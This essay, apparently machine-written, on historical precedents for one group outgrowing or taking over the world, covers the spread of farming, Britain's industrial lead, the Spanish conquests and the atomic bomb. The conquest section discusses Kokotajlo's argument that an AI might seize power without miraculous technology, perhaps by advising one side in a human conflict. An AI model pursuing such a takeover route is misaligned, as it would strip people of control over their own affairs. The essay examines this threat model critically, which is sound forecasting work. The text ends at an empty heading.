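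The extent to which farmers replaced foragers varied by region. Britain's first farmers came from continental Europe, and little local forager ancestry remained after they arrived. Farmers in Japan arrived from Korea in several waves and had children with the local foragers. Silva and Vander Linden (2017), in *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, used 14,535 radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East to show that population changed differently where foragers were already well established, and that these differences predict how much farmers and foragers mixed. Foragers in parts of the Congo rainforest and the Kalahari kept their way of life into modern times, though many now have some Bantu ancestry.

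In the Near East, by contrast, farming evidently spread among neighbouring peoples without any one of them replacing the others. Ancient genomes show that the early farmers of Anatolia, the Levant and western Iran were genetically distinct, and that each group descended mainly from local foragers. Hanson's account of locals joining in fits this early stage and southern African herding, but it fits much of Europe badly.

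The Danish case fits Hanson's argument particularly badly. Foragers there lived near farmers for over a thousand years, with a good deal of contact towards the end, yet few of them took up farming before migrants brought it north. They could have learned to plant wheat, but rich fishing may have given them little reason to, or the crops may have grown poorly so far north. Hanson himself found in his 1998 paper that farming mostly replaced hunting instead of complementing it, because the two competed for land and labour. This competition makes imitation less useful to foragers who are losing their land.

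The farmers who moved into Europe therefore came close to taking it over, as they and their descendants grew from a small minority to most of its population. But they fell well short of taking over the world, because two thousand years ago Europe held less than a fifth of the world's people by the usual estimates, and the descendants of other first farmers had filled China and much of India, Africa and the Americas.

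### A head start of three thousand years

Suppose one region starts farming 3,000 years before another of equal population, and doubles its population every 900 years while the second stays the same. After 3,000 years, the first region has doubled about 3.3 times and has about ten times as many people as the second. If it began with 1% of the world's population and nobody else grew, it would now hold a little over 9%.

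A 3,000-year lag is realistic, since farming took about that long to cross Europe. The tenfold lead is probably too high. At the slower rate of Zahid and colleagues, a population would double only 1.8 times in 3,000 years, growing by a factor of 3.4, and if foragers grew just as fast, farmers would have no lead. Growth would also slow as a region ran out of land to farm.

Latecomers could catch up quickly because they received crops and animals that others had spent thousands of years domesticating. A region that trailed by a factor of ten but grew one percentage point a year faster would close the gap in 230 years. In much of Europe, however, the region caught up through the descendants of the early farmers rather than through the foragers who had lived there.

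Whether the world accelerated together depends on the length of the period considered. Over ten thousand years, people on every inhabited continent except Australia took up farming, which began independently in several places, and world population grew far faster than before. Within a period of one or two thousand years, however, the first farmers in a region multiplied while foragers a few hundred kilometres away lived much as their ancestors had. At the farming growth rate, a region that started two thousand years before its neighbours would double its population just over twice, reaching nearly five times its starting level before they began farming.

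## Industrialisation: Britain's lead and the gap between countries

Britain's industrialisation is the strongest modern counterexample to Hanson's claim. Early farmers could be thousands of years ahead of their neighbours and still double their numbers only a few times before the neighbours caught up. Industry made economies grow so much faster that a lead of one or two generations began to matter. Great Britain had about seven million people in 1750, roughly 1% of the world's population. By 1880 the United Kingdom, which then included Ireland, made almost a quarter of the world's manufactured goods.

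### How fast Britain grew

British growth was slow by modern standards. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry (2022) reports estimates that he and four colleagues built from farm accounts, industrial records and trade statistics.

| Period | Output per head, % a year | Population, % a year | Total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650s–1700 (England only) | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
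| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| 1850s–1870 | 0.58 | 1.54 | 2.12 |
| 1700–1870 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

(Broadberry prints 0.12 for total output after the 1850s, but this looks like a misprint, since the other two columns add up to 2.12.)

At 0.48% a year, income per head takes about 145 years to double. British income per head had grown faster in the late seventeenth century, but the population was shrinking slightly then. After 1750, population and income per head both kept rising, which was new. A country's share of world output depends on its population as well as its income per head, and nearly two-thirds of the growth in British output between 1700 and 1870 came from population growth.

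The acceleration was also gradual. Total output grew by about 0.5% a year in the early eighteenth century, and the growth rate took roughly another hundred years to reach 2%. At that rate the economy doubled about every 33 years, less than half as fast as in Hanson's industrial mode.

Economists used to think the break was much sharper. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut this estimate to about 0.5%. Much of the difference comes from the weight given to cotton, which grew far faster than most other industries. If cotton output grows by 6% a year and everything else by 1%, total output grows by 2.5% when cotton has a weight of 30%, but by 1.5% when it has a weight of 10%.

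McCloskey (2009), in *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories*, finds the revised figures too low to believe because they leave almost no productivity growth for glass, chemicals, shoemaking or instruments, where historians of these industries have found plenty. She also thinks that national income figures miss much of the value of new products. She may well be right, and Broadberry's estimates are not an independent check, because for industry after 1700 they rest largely on Crafts and Harley's index. But the dispute makes little difference here. McCloskey says income per head doubled between 1780 and 1860, while Broadberry's rates imply a rise of about two-thirds, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point in annual growth.

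The boom after 1850 is less certain. Broadberry estimates that income per head grew by 0.58% a year. Figures from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated output for the whole world, imply about 1.6%, and Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of the British economy* (2022) gives 2.06%. Broadberry's 0.58% is hard to reconcile with another Broadberry table, which gives 1.11% for the 1830s to the 1860s. The 2.06% figure is suspiciously close to the growth rate of total output, so it may not be a per-head figure.

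Britain also gained from having fewer downturns. Broadberry (2017) argues that economies did better over the long run because they shrank less often and less severely, not because they grew faster in good years. Suppose an economy grows by 2% in six years out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the other four, for an average of 0.4% a year. If it shrinks in only two years out of ten, the average rises to 1.2%, even though growth in good years is unchanged. This kind of advantage is hard to trace to any one invention, and other countries couldn't acquire it by obtaining British machines.

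### Britain's share of the world

McCloskey reproduces Maddison's figures for the United Kingdom's population and income per head. Multiplying the two gives total output, and dividing that by Maddison's world totals gives Britain's share.

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK output, billions of 1990 dollars | 2.8 | 10.8 | 36 | 100 | 225 |
| World output, billions of 1990 dollars | 248 | 371 | 695 | 1,110 | 2,730 |
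| UK share | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% |

The early figures are rough. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) point out in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's data contained a lot of guesswork, and that he put many poor countries at or near a bare subsistence income of $400 a head.

Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he uses that figure to gauge how much a country leading in AI might increase its share. In Maddison's estimates, Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but most of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. The share rose about threefold from 1700 to 1870, and by a factor of 1.7 from 1820 to 1870. Threefold is therefore a generous estimate of how much Britain's share of total output rose during the Industrial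 Revolution, and eightfold is far too high.

Britain's share of manufacturing rose much more. The usual estimates come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch and appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| Share of world manufacturing, % | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Rest of Europe | 21.3 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
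| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The often-quoted rise in Britain's share of world manufacturing from about 2% to 23% matches Bairoch's estimates. It overstates Britain's weight in the world economy, because Britain specialised in manufactures and bought much of its food and raw materials abroad.

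Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives Britain an even higher share, 31.8% in 1870, but the true share was probably closer to Bairoch's. The ten countries with a figure for that year add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for China or Japan, whereas Bairoch gave China alone 12.5% in 1880.

Britain's results on the four measurements depend heavily on whether one looks at total output or only at manufacturing.

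| | Total output | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 2.9% in 1700 | 1.9% in 1750 |
| Fastest excess growth, points a year | 1.2 (1820–70) | 2.9 (1800–60) |
| Share stopped rising | about 1870 | about 1880 |
| Largest share | 9% | 23% |

If Britain had kept its largest growth lead over the rest of the world in manufacturing after 1860, it would have made half of the world's manufactures by about 1909. At its 1820–70 growth lead in total output, it would have reached half of world output only in the 2060s. But by the end of the nineteenth century, the rest of the world was growing faster than Britain.

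### Laws against copying

The British government tried to keep skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. From 1719 it was a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and craftsmen abroad who ignored an order to come home could lose their property in Britain. In the 1770s and 1780s Parliament also banned the export of many textile machines and ironworking tools.

These laws caused delay and inconvenience but failed to keep the main inventions in Britain. Richard Arkwright patented his water frame, a water-powered cotton-spinning machine, in 1769. By 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, was running a mill on Arkwright's system near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by one of Arkwright's partners, left England in 1789 and had similar machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire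 mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, in 1799. His son John later founded a works near Liège that made steam engines and locomotives.

Parliament lifted its restrictions in stages. It let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824, allowed the export of many machines under licence from 1825, and dropped the remaining restrictions on machinery exports in 1843.

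Germany therefore got the water frame working about 15 years after Britain, and the United States about 21 years after. At the growth rate of the late eighteenth century, the British economy took 57 years to double, so keeping the water frame secret gave Britain a lead of about a third of a doubling at most. Secrecy can't explain why Britain's industrial lead lasted so much longer.

### How the followers caught up

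A country with one mill was not yet industrialised. The Sourcebook's shares of world manufacturing, divided by each country's population, show how far the countries that followed Britain had industrialised by 1870 and 1913. The ratios between countries are more reliable than the shares themselves, because the countries missing from the 1870 total affect every share in the same proportion.

| Manufacturing per head, Britain = 100 | 1870 | 1913 |
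|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 56 | 89 |
| United States | 57 | 119 |
| Germany | 33 | 79 |
| France | 26 | 50 |

Belgium had coal, a long tradition of metalworking and the Cockerills, and it was the first country on the continent to industrialise on a large scale. Germany started later but was catching up quickly by 1900. Bairoch's index of manufacturing per head, which Macmillan reproduces, sets Britain's 1900 level at 100 and puts Germany at 52 in 1900 and 85 in 1913. Britain had passed 52 in the early 1850s and 85 in the late 1870s, so Germany was nearly 50 years behind in 1900 and about 35 years behind in 1913.

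Germany lagged Britain by 35 to 50 years. With output doubling every 33 years, that is one to one and a half doublings, enough to double or nearly triple the size of Britain's economy relative to Germany's, but far too little to take a country from 1% of world output to half.

Average incomes took longer to converge than factory methods did. In 1871 a German industrial worker produced 92% as much as a British one, and by 1911 produced 28% more, according to Broadberry. Yet output per worker in the whole German economy was only 60% of Britain's in 1871, and did not overtake Britain's until between 1950 and 1973. Half of Germany's workers were still in farming in 1871, compared with 22% in Britain, and farm workers produced much less than the average. Germany took another century to move most of its workforce off the land and improve its services.

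The United States had overtaken Britain much earlier, with income per head passing Britain's around the 1890s. In 1870, its output per industrial worker was already about 50% higher than Britain's, but half of its workers were still in farming, as in Germany. Broadberry attributes the overtaking mostly to the later move out of farming and to gains in services, because America's advantage in industry already existed and did not grow much over the very long run.

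Works in Progress gives more weight to the kind of technology America developed. The country had cheap fuel, raw materials and space, but few skilled workers. American firms therefore built machines that needed a lot of material but little skill, and used them to make long runs of identical goods for a large home market. British firms could read about these methods but often could not use them profitably. As late as 1938–39, Ford paid 50% more for steel in Britain than in the United States. In cotton, about 90% of American spindles were of the newer ring type by 1913, compared with only 25% of British ones. Lancashire had good reason to keep its older machines, because it had plenty of skilled spinners who could run them cheaply and were about 10% more productive than New England's ring spinners.

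A country that catches up by copying the leader's methods can then move ahead with methods of its own. Britain lost its lead partly because it couldn't copy America's methods as readily as America had copied British ones.

Japan was slower. It opened to Western technology after the political revolution of 1868, but in 1900 it still made only about 2.4% of the world's manufactures, a smaller share than in 1750. Its income per head kept gaining on Britain's between the wars, fell sharply in the Second World War, and caught up only in the decades after it. Most poor countries started later still. The economist Bénétrix and his co-authors find that less industrialised countries tended to grow faster in manufacturing than more industrialised ones from 1920 to 1990, with the fastest industrial growth between 1950 and 1973. These countries trailed Britain by a century or more, long enough for at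 least three doublings at Britain's nineteenth-century growth rate.

### The Great Divergence

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gave the gap between Europe and Asia its usual name in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around modern Shanghai, was about as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. Older accounts had Europe pulling ahead from 1500 or earlier. If Pomeranz is right, Europe's richest regions broke away from Asia's suddenly after 1800, whereas the older accounts imply that industry only sped up a centuries-old trend.

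Broadberry and Zhai put the break in between, at about 1700. They compare the leading regions on each continent, because an average for all of China, which had 160 million people in 1600, is a poor measure of a region of 20 million.

| Region and period | Total output, % a year | Output per head, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| Holland, 1620s–1660s | −0.18 | −0.86 |
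| Holland, 1720s–1800s | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Britain, 1690s–1830s | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Yangzi Delta, 1690s–1840s | 0.17 | −0.23 |
| All China, 1690s–1840s | 0.40 | −0.30 |

Britain's income per head grew about 0.57 percentage points a year faster than the Yangzi Delta's, which multiplies the ratio between them by about 2.2 over 140 years. A local acceleration in Britain explains only about three-fifths of this widening. The rest came from decline in the Delta, where the population was growing faster than the farmland.

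In an interview with Mäkelä (2026), Broadberry defended the date of 1700 against Pomeranz's book. Pomeranz has since accepted that the divergence began in the eighteenth century, so their views are now closer. Broadberry and Zhai also blame weak innovation in China, but their evidence for this is thinner. They had to assume that China's capital grew at the same rate as its output, and they measured education by the number of book titles. The decline in income per head doesn't depend on those assumptions.

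Between the 1540s and the 1620s, Holland's output grew more than fourfold and its income per head doubled, which is faster growth per head than Britain managed during the Industrial Revolution. Holland sped up well before its neighbours, with new trade routes, a huge merchant fleet and a workforce that was leaving farming early. Its total output then stalled for most of two centuries. Eighty years of fast growth still left it a small economy, and the Netherlands as a whole had only about 1% of world output in 1700.

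India was getting poorer before British factories could have affected it. Broadberry and Zhai find that its income per head fell through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and in Bairoch's figures South Asia's share of world manufacturing slipped from 24.5% in 1750 to 19.7% in 1800. By 1900 that share had collapsed to 1.7%. Some of the fall reflects growth elsewhere, but India's manufacturing per head also fell, from 7 to 1 on Bairoch's index between 1750 and 1900. Both index numbers are rounded and the first is partly guesswork, but they imply that India's total manufacturing output shrank even though its population grew.

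Merchants and Mechanics' *More on the Division of the World*, a summary of work by the economist Jeffrey Williamson, describes how cheap British machine-made cloth undercut Indian weavers and many Indian workers moved into growing raw cotton. The sharpest change came after 1830, when long-distance trade began to grow much faster. Factory production in one place therefore reduced manufacturing elsewhere, at least for several generations.

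Incomes diverged too, though less than manufacturing did. South Asia's income per head was about 53% of Western Europe's in 1700 and 18% in 1913. Most poor regions were still growing, though slowly, and some of Britain's gains reached them through trade. As British manufactures became cheaper, a given amount of food or raw material bought more of them. Poor countries' export prices, relative to their import prices, were about 2.5 times as high at the end of the nineteenth century as at the start.

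India gained little from this, and China lost heavily. China's main import was opium, which Britain had forced it to accept by war, while the prices of its silk and cotton exports fell. By the end of the century, its exports bought only two-fifths as much. Western powers also made China, the Ottoman Empire and much of Latin America sign treaties that typically capped tariffs at about 5%, and Britain expected its colonies to trade freely. The United States protected its young industries with tariffs. Most of the poor world was not free to do the same, though it is still disputed whether tariffs would have helped India or China industrialise.

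### Coal, colonies and craftsmen

The reasons for Britain's lead help show how long any such lead can last. Robert Allen's explanation starts with the prices of fuel and labour. London's growth made firewood expensive, so people turned to coal, which was abundant in Britain. Trade and the growth of cities kept wages high. Abundant coal and high wages made it worthwhile to invent machines that burned coal and saved labour, though in other countries the same machines often cost more than they saved.

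A hypothetical example shows how this could protect a lead and then end it. Suppose a machine saves ten shillings of labour a week in Britain and burns six shillings' worth of coal. In a country with half the wages and twice the coal price, it saves five shillings of labour and burns twelve shillings' worth of coal, so nobody buys it, however well they know the design. If engineers then cut its coal use by five-sixths, as they had done for steam engines by the 1840s, the foreign buyer still saves five shillings but burns only two shillings' worth of coal. On this account, Britain's improvements made its technology worth copying. The theory fits Belgium, which had coal, and the United States, which had high wages. It fits Brügelmann's mill less well, though his machines ran on water power.

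Pomeranz agrees that coal was important but argues that colonies were too. Britain was running short of land for food, fuel and fibre, as was the Yangzi Delta. Coal replaced wood, and the Americas supplied cotton and sugar, produced largely by slaves. He calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland in the country.

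The economists Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor tested this with a model of the British economy. They found that British growth would have been much the same without the Americas, because Britain could have bought cotton, timber and corn from Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia. But if an enemy such as France had cut Britain off from foreign markets, income per head would have risen by only 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of 45%. The model may miss things that prices don't capture, such as how quickly Eastern Europe could have planted more. Still, it is good evidence that access to trade mattered more than owning any particular colony, though Clark and his colleagues also credit British naval power with keeping that trade open.

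Joel Mokyr explains Britain's lead mainly by ideas and skills. In his account, the Enlightenment encouraged people across Europe to experiment and to apply science to practical problems. Britain's advantage was its supply of skilled craftsmen, trained through apprenticeships, who could turn ideas into working machines. His view is consistent with the growth accounts for 1690–1840, in which rising efficiency explains almost all of the growth in British income per head and extra capital explains very little. Crafts thinks Allen's and Mokyr's explanations are compatible, since inventors could respond to high wages while drawing on Enlightenment science.

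The three accounts differ on how local the acceleration was likely to be. If Mokyr is right, the main ingredient already existed in much of Europe, so Britain's neighbours should have followed quickly, and they did. If Allen is right, one country could lead for several decades even when its designs were public. If Pomeranz is right, Britain's lead depended partly on land and forced labour overseas, an advantage closer to conquest than to invention.

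### One country or one region

Hanson thinks Western Europe accelerated as a unit, with Britain gaining little on its neighbours. He bases this view on the study by Clark and his colleagues, which he quotes in *Britain Was Too Small* on Overcoming Bias.

The study shows only that Britain needed foreign customers and suppliers, and many of them were in Asia and the Near East, which did not accelerate with it. Britain also grew much faster than its neighbours. Its share of Europe's manufacturing rose from 8% in 1750 to 37% in 1860, and its share of Western Europe's total output rose from 13% in 1700 to 27% in 1870. For about a century, the acceleration was concentrated in Britain much more than Hanson allows.

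His better argument comes from what happened next. Between 1750 and 1900, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose by 16.6 percentage points, the rest of Europe's by 22.2, and America's by 23.5. So nearly three-quarters of the combined gain went to countries that had started after Britain and largely copied it. Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output at each of Maddison's dates, despite its empire, its navy and laws meant to keep its methods secret. The whole empire produced about a fifth in 1913, but most of that came from India and other conquered or settled lands, and India's economy was growing slowly.

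The opposite reading is strongest if one treats Western Europe and the countries its emigrants dominated (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as one group. On Maddison's figures, this group had about 14% of the world's people and 25% of its output in 1820. By 1913 it had 21% of the people and 54% of the output. Belgium had caught up with Britain by 1900, but Bengal had not, and most of Asia did not begin to close the gap until the 1950s or later.

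This group was not tiny when it started, however, and it grew through settlement as well as invention. Settlers took over most of North America, and tens of millions of Europeans followed them. The United States, which began by copying British machines, is the extreme case. Its share of world output rose from under 2% in 1820 to 19% in 1913 and 27% in 1950, a much larger rise than Britain's. Even that peak was less than half of world output. The highest national share since 1700 in Maddison's estimates was China's in 1820, at about a third, before China had any modern industry.

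## The Spanish conquests and the atomic bomb: large advantages without faster growth

People who worry about AI often cite the Spanish conquests and the atomic bomb as precedents, but neither is a good example of growth accelerating in only one part of the world. Britain and its emigrants gained on the rest of the world partly by growing faster and partly by taking land, whereas sixteenth-century Spain gained its empire almost entirely by conquest. In 1945 the United States acquired a weapon thousands of times as powerful for its weight as any earlier explosive, but its economy grew no faster as a result.

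### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for AI Impacts by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés there, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, and in 1520 a Spanish force twice its size arrived to arrest Cortés. He defeated it and added the survivors to his own army. That summer the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled, and the Spaniards fought their way out of the city with heavy losses.

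The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, and raised a general revolt while smallpox spread through the region. When Cortés besieged the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The city fell in August. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending. He promised the emperor, Atahualpa, a peaceful meeting and ambushed him there. Pizarro gave orders through him for several months and then killed him. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards did not complete the conquest until 1572.

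If the Aztec empire had five million people, Cortés went from commanding 500 people to ruling ten thousand times as many in 28 months. That is about 13 doublings, or one every two months, which is only about five times slower than a foom of sixty doublings in two years. But only the number of people under his command grew, while Mexico's population fell over the same period.

### Taking over without outgrowing

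Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and others that a group needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world, so it must either start out large or grow much faster than the rest for a while. He replied that the conquistadors did neither, yet defeated far larger states with technology and cunning that were better than their enemies', but not enormously so.

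His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal and had largely done so by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them to use the weapons expertly and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better. He suggests that they would have lacked experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades, but Moctezuma and Atahualpa had never dealt with such people. The conquerors also won while fighting one another. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without any miraculous new technology, perhaps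 by advising one group of people in a conflict with another.

Kokotajlo wrote the post before studying the conquests in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading histories had not changed his overall opinion. Still, the thought experiment is only a guess, and the evidence for superior cunning comes largely from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards wrote to present the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. Such accounts would probably show clever Spaniards and gullible emperors whatever really happened.

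### Allies and smallpox

At the siege of Tenochtitlan, local allies made up about 99% of Cortés's army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. The siege was therefore mostly a war between Mexican states, though a small foreign contingent ended up in power. Kokotajlo reasonably counts winning these allies as part of the Spaniards' skill, but Cortés's thousand or so men did not defeat the empire alone.

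The other common explanation is disease. Matthew Barnett objected to Kokotajlo's post in its comments. He cited books by Alfred Crosby, Charles Mann and Jared Diamond, and thought most historians believed that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. By some estimates, these diseases eventually killed 90% to 95% of the people in the Americas. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though he thought many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had some immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans in Africa died of malaria until they had quinine.

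Kokotajlo answered that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. He also argued that losing even 90% of its people would weaken an empire only about tenfold, while the invaders had started with perhaps a thousandth of its strength. Barnett thought Kokotajlo badly underestimated the damage, because a state that loses nine-tenths of its people can hardly function. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading more history.

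The order of events in Mexico partly supports both of them. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage, so he first gained control without it. But he lost control within months and regained it only after the epidemic, with a huge allied army. In Peru, an epidemic had already killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Epidemics don't complicate the case of Afonso's campaign, but he took ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them.

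The conquests are good evidence that a small force can sometimes take over a large state quickly, but weaker evidence that a modest advantage is enough. Horses and steel armour may have been a greater advantage than Kokotajlo allows, since the Aztecs and Incas had no time to learn how to fight cavalry. Even these conquests covered only a small part of humanity. Angus Maddison estimated that all of Latin America had about 4% of the world's people in 1500, although other estimates are much higher. The conquerors also didn't keep their gains for long. The Spanish crown soon took over the government of Mexico, and rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541.

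### What the empire did for Spanish growth

Leandro Prados de la Escosura and two colleagues reconstructed Spain's output from indirect evidence such as church tithes and the size of towns. They summarise their work for VoxEU.

| Period | Output per head, % a year | Population, % a year | Total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1474–1517 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1517–1572 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
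| 1572–1647 | −0.69 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
| 1647–1814 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Spanish growth sped up by about half a percentage point a year after the conquests. The boom lasted 55 years, but output fell over the next 75, and by 1647 it was about 4% lower than in 1517, two years before Cortés landed in Mexico. Holland had no silver mines of its own, yet its economy grew more than twice as fast as Spain's in the sixteenth century. The conquests probably don't explain all of the Spanish boom, because output was already growing before them and Spain was relatively rich before American silver arrived.

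Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022), in *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, estimate the effect of the silver by comparing Spain with a weighted average of other European countries, chosen to match Spain as closely as possible before 1500. Spain's income per head was nearly 40% higher than this average by 1600 and 40% lower by 1750. Spain therefore grew about a third of a percentage point a year faster than the average for a century, then more than half a point a year slower for 150 years.

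Their explanation is that silver raised prices in Spain, so foreign goods became cheaper than Spanish ones and local industry declined. They also think the silver helped the crown and various lobbies escape political control. VoxEU suggests another cause, heavy taxes on Spanish towns to pay for wars in Europe. These explanations are compatible, since an empire can both bring in silver and lead a country into wars. The dates are harder to reconcile, because in the table Spanish income per head had been falling for nearly thirty years by 1600, when Charotti and colleagues find Spain far ahead.

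The comparison also covers only how Spain would have fared if it had received the silver through trade, as its neighbours did. It can't show what would have happened if no silver had reached Europe. *The Cross of Gold* (Kedrosky and Palma, 2025) finds a similar pattern in Portugal, where income per head in 1800 was 40% lower than it would have been without gold from Brazil. This supports the Spanish result, although the two studies share an author and a method.

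In Maddison's estimates, Spain's share of world output was about 2% in 1500, 1600 and 1700. Latin America's output roughly halved between 1500 and 1600, so the combined share of Spain and the lands it conquered fell.

### The bomb

In 1940 no explosive was twice as effective as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was five million times, according to AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. The gain between 1940 and 1945 was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, the largest jump in the group's survey of technical records.

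The first atomic bomb took six and a half years of work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later. Engineers then built factories to separate uranium and make plutonium, while the laboratory at Los Alamos worked out how to set off a bomb. There were very many steps, though there is no agreed count. A graph of the most powerful explosive would have shown no progress until the first test in July 1945, which released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.

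Part of the reason for the jump is physical. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, and Grace (2015) suggests that the first nuclear weapons had to be very powerful to work at all. She compares this to shops selling toothpaste only in large buckets. People would buy a bucket if they had no other choice, but few would if shops also sold small tubes. Similarly, governments might have started with a small nuclear weapon and improved it gradually if they could have bought one cheaply.

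The jump mostly disappears if one compares explosives by cost instead of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. With development costs included, the first nine bombs averaged about $111,000 per ton. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of nuclear bombs, because the price of TNT leaves out casings and fuses. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* finds that, per death caused, the first nuclear weapons cost about as much as firebombing, but that nuclear weapons were roughly ten times cheaper by 1950.

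The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, was a large industrial effort. It cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, just under 1% of a year's American output at the time, and about 90% of the money went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium. British and Canadian scientists helped, and the United States already had the world's largest economy.

### Four years alone

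The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*.

Several Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall passed on information from Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes describe the search for a fourth spy there in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. American security officers tapped telephones and followed people, but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos during the war.

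In a conversation reported in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said that the spies had saved one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. He had an obvious motive to play down the spies' help, but the Federation of American Scientists also cites estimates of about two years. The historian Wellerstein, in *Why spy?* (2015), thinks the saving is very hard to measure. Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information, so they repeated the work. They also had to solve for themselves most of the problems of producing uranium and plutonium, which was the bulk of the job.

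So without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. The extra time could have mattered because the American stockpile was doubling about every ten months, from four bombs after the tests in the summer of 1946 to more than a hundred by 1950. Two more years would have allowed over two further doublings. But other countries would probably have caught up before long. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and Britain, which knew much of the design from its wartime work, tested its own in 1952. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals wanted secrecy to make a bomb slower and more expensive for others to build, and never expected it to protect the monopoly forever.

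The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less control over other countries than one might expect. With four bombs it could destroy cities but not occupy the Soviet Union, and American leaders rejected a preventive war. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, although only the United States had the bomb, and the Americans supplied the city by air.

The atomic bomb did not speed up American growth either, though it was the largest jump in the technical records. On Maddison's figures, American output grew by about 3.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, while world output grew by about 4.9%. The bomb probably did not cause this gap, since Europe and Japan were rebuilding and catching up. But a cheaper way of destroying cities does not help anyone produce more, and nuclear reactors never made electricity cheap enough to speed up growth.

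### Capability, power and growth

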